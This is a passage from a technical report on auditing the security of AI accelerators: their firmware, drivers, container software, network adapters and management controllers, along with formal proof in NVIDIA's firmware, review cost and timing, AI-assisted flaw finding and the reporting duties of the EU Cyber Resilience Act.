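- They install an older, genuinely signed version that has a known flaw. The device should refuse it, or its attestation report should at least cause the customer's verifier to reject it.
- They cut the power during an update. The device should return to a working, genuine version.
- They try every debugging port on a production chip. Each port should stay locked, or the chip should erase its secrets before opening it.

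These tests don't require source code, so an independent laboratory could run most of them on a card it bought. They show only that the device runs the vendor's firmware, not that the firmware is free of errors.

### Formal proof in NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA writes some of its firmware in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. Programmers attach a contract to a function, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A function that copies a list into a buffer with 100 places might require a list of at most 100 entries. SPARK's prover must show that every call meets this requirement, whatever input the device receives. If it can't, the programmer has to change the code or the contract.

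NVIDIA first tried the SPARK programming language at the end of 2018, when a small team converted nearly all the C code in two programs in three months. By mid-2022, over 50 developers had SPARK training, and NVIDIA was using it in many parts of its GPU firmware and in start-up code built into its chips. James Xu, an NVIDIA manager, says that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. These details come from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools and has an interest in presenting a success.

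Xu adds that outside auditors don't have to read such code line by line for overflows and misused pointers. That is reasonable if the auditors can check the proofs. But most of the issues Google found in Intel TDX in 2023 were of other kinds. To rule out logic errors as well, a proof needs a correct specification of what the firmware should do, and a reviewer still has to read that specification.

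Proofs also assume that the processor works correctly. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes an exercise in which two hackers attacked NVIDIA firmware written in SPARK. They found a vulnerability in RISC-V, the instruction set of the processor that ran the firmware, and exploited it by causing a brief fault in the chip. Moy, who works for AdaCore, considers this a success for SPARK because the hackers had to look beyond the software. The attack is also a good reason to test the firmware and the chip together. Moy also notes that SPARK's prover doesn't detect programs that run out of memory.

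NVIDIA proves only selected modules. *Proving Safety at Scale*, by Bristol, summarises a conference talk by NVIDIA staff about SPARK code that calls C functions. The prover checks that each call meets the function's requirements, but it can't check what the C code does next, so NVIDIA has to test that part. Each chipset has 10 to 40 small processors, and a reviewer would need a list of which modules have proofs and what the proofs cover. Chen (2024), in *Binary lifting and formal verification of control algorithms in embedded firmware*, fuzzed NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell firmware, including SPARK modules, to complement proof.

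Adding proofs to existing C code is harder. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, applied six automatic analysis tools to the main module of Intel TDX. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* attributes many of the difficulties to tools that could not parse the code or did not support features common in firmware. Some of the tools' developers have begun to fix this.

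### Drivers, libraries and containers

To audit the kernel-mode driver, a reviewer first lists every request that an ordinary program can send to it. The reviewer then follows each value in those requests to the places where the driver uses it and checks that nothing can change it on the way. After finding one unsafe pattern, the reviewer searches for every other instance of it.

The size of the interface largely determines how long this takes. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command. If reading the code behind each type takes 15 minutes, one person would need about 50 working days to read it all.

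Fuzzing can find combinations of requests that a human reader would miss. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches and build new inputs from the ones that reached new code. To test a driver, they have to generate sequences of requests, because a flaw such as a use after free appears only when several requests interact. Chen ran GPU firmware in an emulator, which imitates the hardware in software. Emulation makes testing easier to expand, but it can miss behaviour the emulator doesn't imitate, so reviewers should repeat the tests on real cards.

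A fuzzer that no longer finds crashes may be stuck at a check that its inputs never pass. Reviewers should therefore report how much of the code the fuzzer reached.

For container software, reviewers list everything that a privileged program takes from a container image, including file paths, settings and libraries, and replace each item with a hostile one. This would have covered both the paths and the setting that Wiz exploited in NVIDIA's toolkit. For user-mode libraries, reviewers send malformed inputs, such as oversized images, while a tool checks each memory access. Outsiders can run this test on compiled code, but a vendor can also read the source to see why a check failed and whether the same error occurs elsewhere.

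### Network adapters, links and management controllers

When a model runs on several servers, its data passes through their network adapters. AI data centres often use data processing units (DPUs), which are adapters with their own computer that takes over networking, encryption and security work from the host. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed secure start-up on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU to install a bootkit, malicious code that runs before the operating system starts. They then attacked the host through direct memory access.

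A compromised DPU can give an attacker a way into the host it is supposed to protect. Reviewers should apply the same signing and rollback tests to the DPU as to the accelerator, then load hostile firmware onto a test DPU and try to reach host and GPU memory it has no permission to use. The IOMMU should block these attempts if it is on, although it is unclear whether it would have stopped the attack on the BlueField-3. The test machine should have the same settings as the production servers, because a pass with the IOMMU on doesn't show that servers with it off are safe.

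Reviewers can test encrypted links with markers, too. They fill the GPU's protected memory with a known value, run a normal workload, and search the recorded traffic for that value. If they don't find it, they have good evidence that the routes the workload used are encrypted. The test does not rule out leaks through timing or unencrypted headers like those Gu and colleagues saw. The vendor may be the only one with equipment fast enough to run this test on NVLink.

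Reviewers should treat the management controller as a small server. They fuzz its network services, check whether an account with limited rights can gain full rights, and repeat the firmware tests. They also record what the controller can change on the accelerator. The controller's firmware often comes from a different supplier, so permission from the accelerator's vendor may not be enough to get the source code.

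### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to serve a private model on a new accelerator. It owns the servers, and customers can only send prompts, but the company's researchers run experiments in containers on the same machines. The company wants to protect the model's weights and its customers' prompts from other customers, malicious code in an experiment, and intruders on its network. Its threat model excludes malicious suppliers and anyone who can open the chip.

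The company hires six reviewers for ten weeks, or 300 person-days. Two specialise in operating-system kernels, two in firmware, one in containers and one in hardware testing. The accelerator's vendor provides source code, design documents and four spare cards.

| Order | Work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat model, design documents, list of interfaces | 30 |
| 2 | Marker tests in every kind of memory | 25 |
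| 3 | Kernel-mode driver | 80 |
| 4 | Container software and libraries | 30 |
| 5 | Firmware and start-up | 60 |
| 6 | Rowhammer, faults and side channels | 25 |
| 7 | Network adapter, links, management controller | 25 |
| 8 | Retests and reports | 25 |

The reviewers run the marker tests early because these tests are quick and a leak would rule out sharing the accelerator. They spend the most time on the driver because malicious code in an experiment could attack it directly. They start the fuzzers and the memory tests in the second week, since these can run day and night while the reviewers read code.

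If an ordinary program takes over the host or reads another program's data, the company keeps the weights off the machines until the vendor has fixed the flaw and the reviewers have tested the fix. Otherwise, the review ends once the reviewers have read the code for every type of request, explained every crash, completed 300 million marker runs without a leak, and run the driver's fuzzer for 14 days without reaching new code.

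If the ten weeks run out before the review is complete, the reviewers list what they have not finished, and the company limits how it uses the accelerator. For example, if the driver audit is incomplete, the researchers' experiments have to move to other machines. The company can still serve the private model on the accelerator, because customers who only send prompts can't call the driver directly.

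### Whether AI helps reviewers or attackers more

AI models could do some of the reading and test-writing. Islam and colleagues expect AI tools to be critical for automating verification as accelerator designs grow, and they cite a neural network that searches chip designs for hardware Trojans. But a specialised detector is weak evidence of what general-purpose models can do in 2026. It is unclear how many real flaws current models find in accelerator drivers and firmware, or how many false alarms reviewers must sort through to find them.

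Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on when they search for flaws. Before a product goes on sale, the vendor and its reviewers have the source code and attackers have nothing to examine. A model that finds flaws at this stage clearly helps defenders, particularly when the flaws are in parts of the chip that nobody can change later.

After release, attackers and defenders can both use an AI model to search NVIDIA's open kernel-mode driver for flaws. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, whereas customers are safe only after the vendor has released a fix and they have installed it. NVIDIA took 113 days to release fixes for Quarkslab's two bugs. If AI shortened the search from a month to a day for everyone (assumed figures), the wait for a fix would become the main problem. Attackers could also use a model to compare a driver before and after a patch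 and work out what the patch fixed, which would endanger customers who update slowly.

Vendors get the most from AI-assisted review if they use it before release and also speed up their fixes. Vendors of closed firmware have a further advantage because attackers have to work from compiled code, but they waste it if they don't search the source first.

### Keeping a review up to date

A review applies only to the versions tested. According to Gu and colleagues, for example, the Foundation Security Processor starts the GPU System Processor on Hopper, but the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can do this on Blackwell. A successful start-up test on an H100 (Hopper) may therefore not cover the firmware that does the same job on a B200 (Blackwell).

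Much of the work is easy to repeat. After each driver or firmware release, a computer can rerun the marker tests and retry the bad firmware images and saved fuzzer inputs. People then only have to read the code that changed, provided the vendor shows them the differences. A new chip generation or a major new feature needs a fresh review.

The published report should list the versions, methods, numbers of trials, failed attacks and untested parts. It should also include a hash of the firmware, as a S.A.F.E. report does.

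Reviewers should also find out how each part can be fixed. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* lists 14 flaws in a small AI computer unrelated to the SPARK language. Several were in its firmware, and NVIDIA fixed all of them with one software update. An update can't change start-up code built into a chip or strengthen weak memory cells. The vendor may be able to work around such a flaw by turning off a feature, and the operator can stop sharing the device, but sometimes the only complete fix is new hardware.

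Parts that nobody can update deserve extra attention before manufacture. Buyers should also settle in the purchase contract who pays for a replacement, because they will have little bargaining power once they own the chips.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

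Manufacturers report through a single platform, whose launch Markovic (2026) describes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The platform passes each report to national security teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The team that first receives a report may delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* explains that a manufacturer that reports late or not at all risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

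These rules appear to cover accelerators. Mondaq lists firmware and integrated circuits as covered, and Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* adds components sold separately. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the reporting duty also applies to older products that the manufacturer no longer supports. The Act generally excludes standalone cloud services, though, so it may cover an NVIDIA card but not a TPU that Google only rents out.

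The reporting duty applies when a manufacturer knows of a real attack. It does not require anyone to look for flaws, and researchers' demonstrations such as GPUThor would not trigger it on their own.

The rules for 2027 come closer to requiring a review. Manufacturers will have to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security and fix vulnerabilities without delay, according to the text at cyberresilienceact.eu. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) also lists requirements that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale and normally have secure default settings, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes these relevant. A vendor might find it hard to justify selling a new GPU for shared servers if its memory clearing is turned off by default.

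The Act has stricter assessment procedures for "important" products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) puts network adapters and the firmware that starts a computer in Class I, and *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101* puts certain hypervisors and container runtimes in Class II. Class I also includes custom chips with security functions. It doesn't name GPUs, and the category depends on a product's core function, so it is unclear whether a GPU that supports confidential computing would qualify. The network adapter in an AI server could therefore face a stricter assessment than the accelerator.

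In one type of assessment, an independent body examines the technical documents, tests samples of critical parts, and has to approve later changes that may affect security. But under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this body can release its report only if the manufacturer agrees. National authorities can ask for the test results, but customers can't. A GPU could therefore pass the examination without its buyers knowing what the examiners tested.

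### Secrecy, delay and cost

Vendors have good reasons to be careful with their source code. NVIDIA might reasonably refuse to show its firmware to Google, a customer that also makes competing chips. An independent laboratory avoids that conflict, and its staff can work at the vendor's offices so the code stays there. Anyone who sees the code could still leak it. The vendor can keep the full report private and publish the scope, methods and results, which are of little use to an attacker once the flaws are fixed.

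Delay is a more serious concern. Vendors replace their chips every few years at most, and a review as long as Google's nine-month study of Intel TDX could take up much of that time if it began at release. But a review can begin before the chip goes on sale, as that one did. Xu had expected firmware to take twice as long to write in SPARK as in C, but he later called the effect on NVIDIA's schedule "a minor annoyance". NVIDIA was writing small, isolated components, and rewriting a complete driver would almost certainly take far longer.

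At an assumed $2,500 per person-day, the 300-day review in the example would cost $750,000. That is 2.5% of the hardware price for a company that spends $30 million on 100 servers (also assumed), but more than the hardware price for a company that buys two. It makes more sense for the vendor to commission one review for all its customers, as under S.A.F.E., though a start-up that sells few chips would find this harder than NVIDIA would.

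Reviewers are also scarce, and more funding can't immediately change that. AdaCore cites an estimate of 2.7 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide at the end of 2021, and few people in the field know GPU internals well. If every vendor ordered a full review next year, many would probably have to wait. Until more people have these skills, reviewers should spend their time on the driver, the container software and the start-up code, and automate the marker and memory tests.
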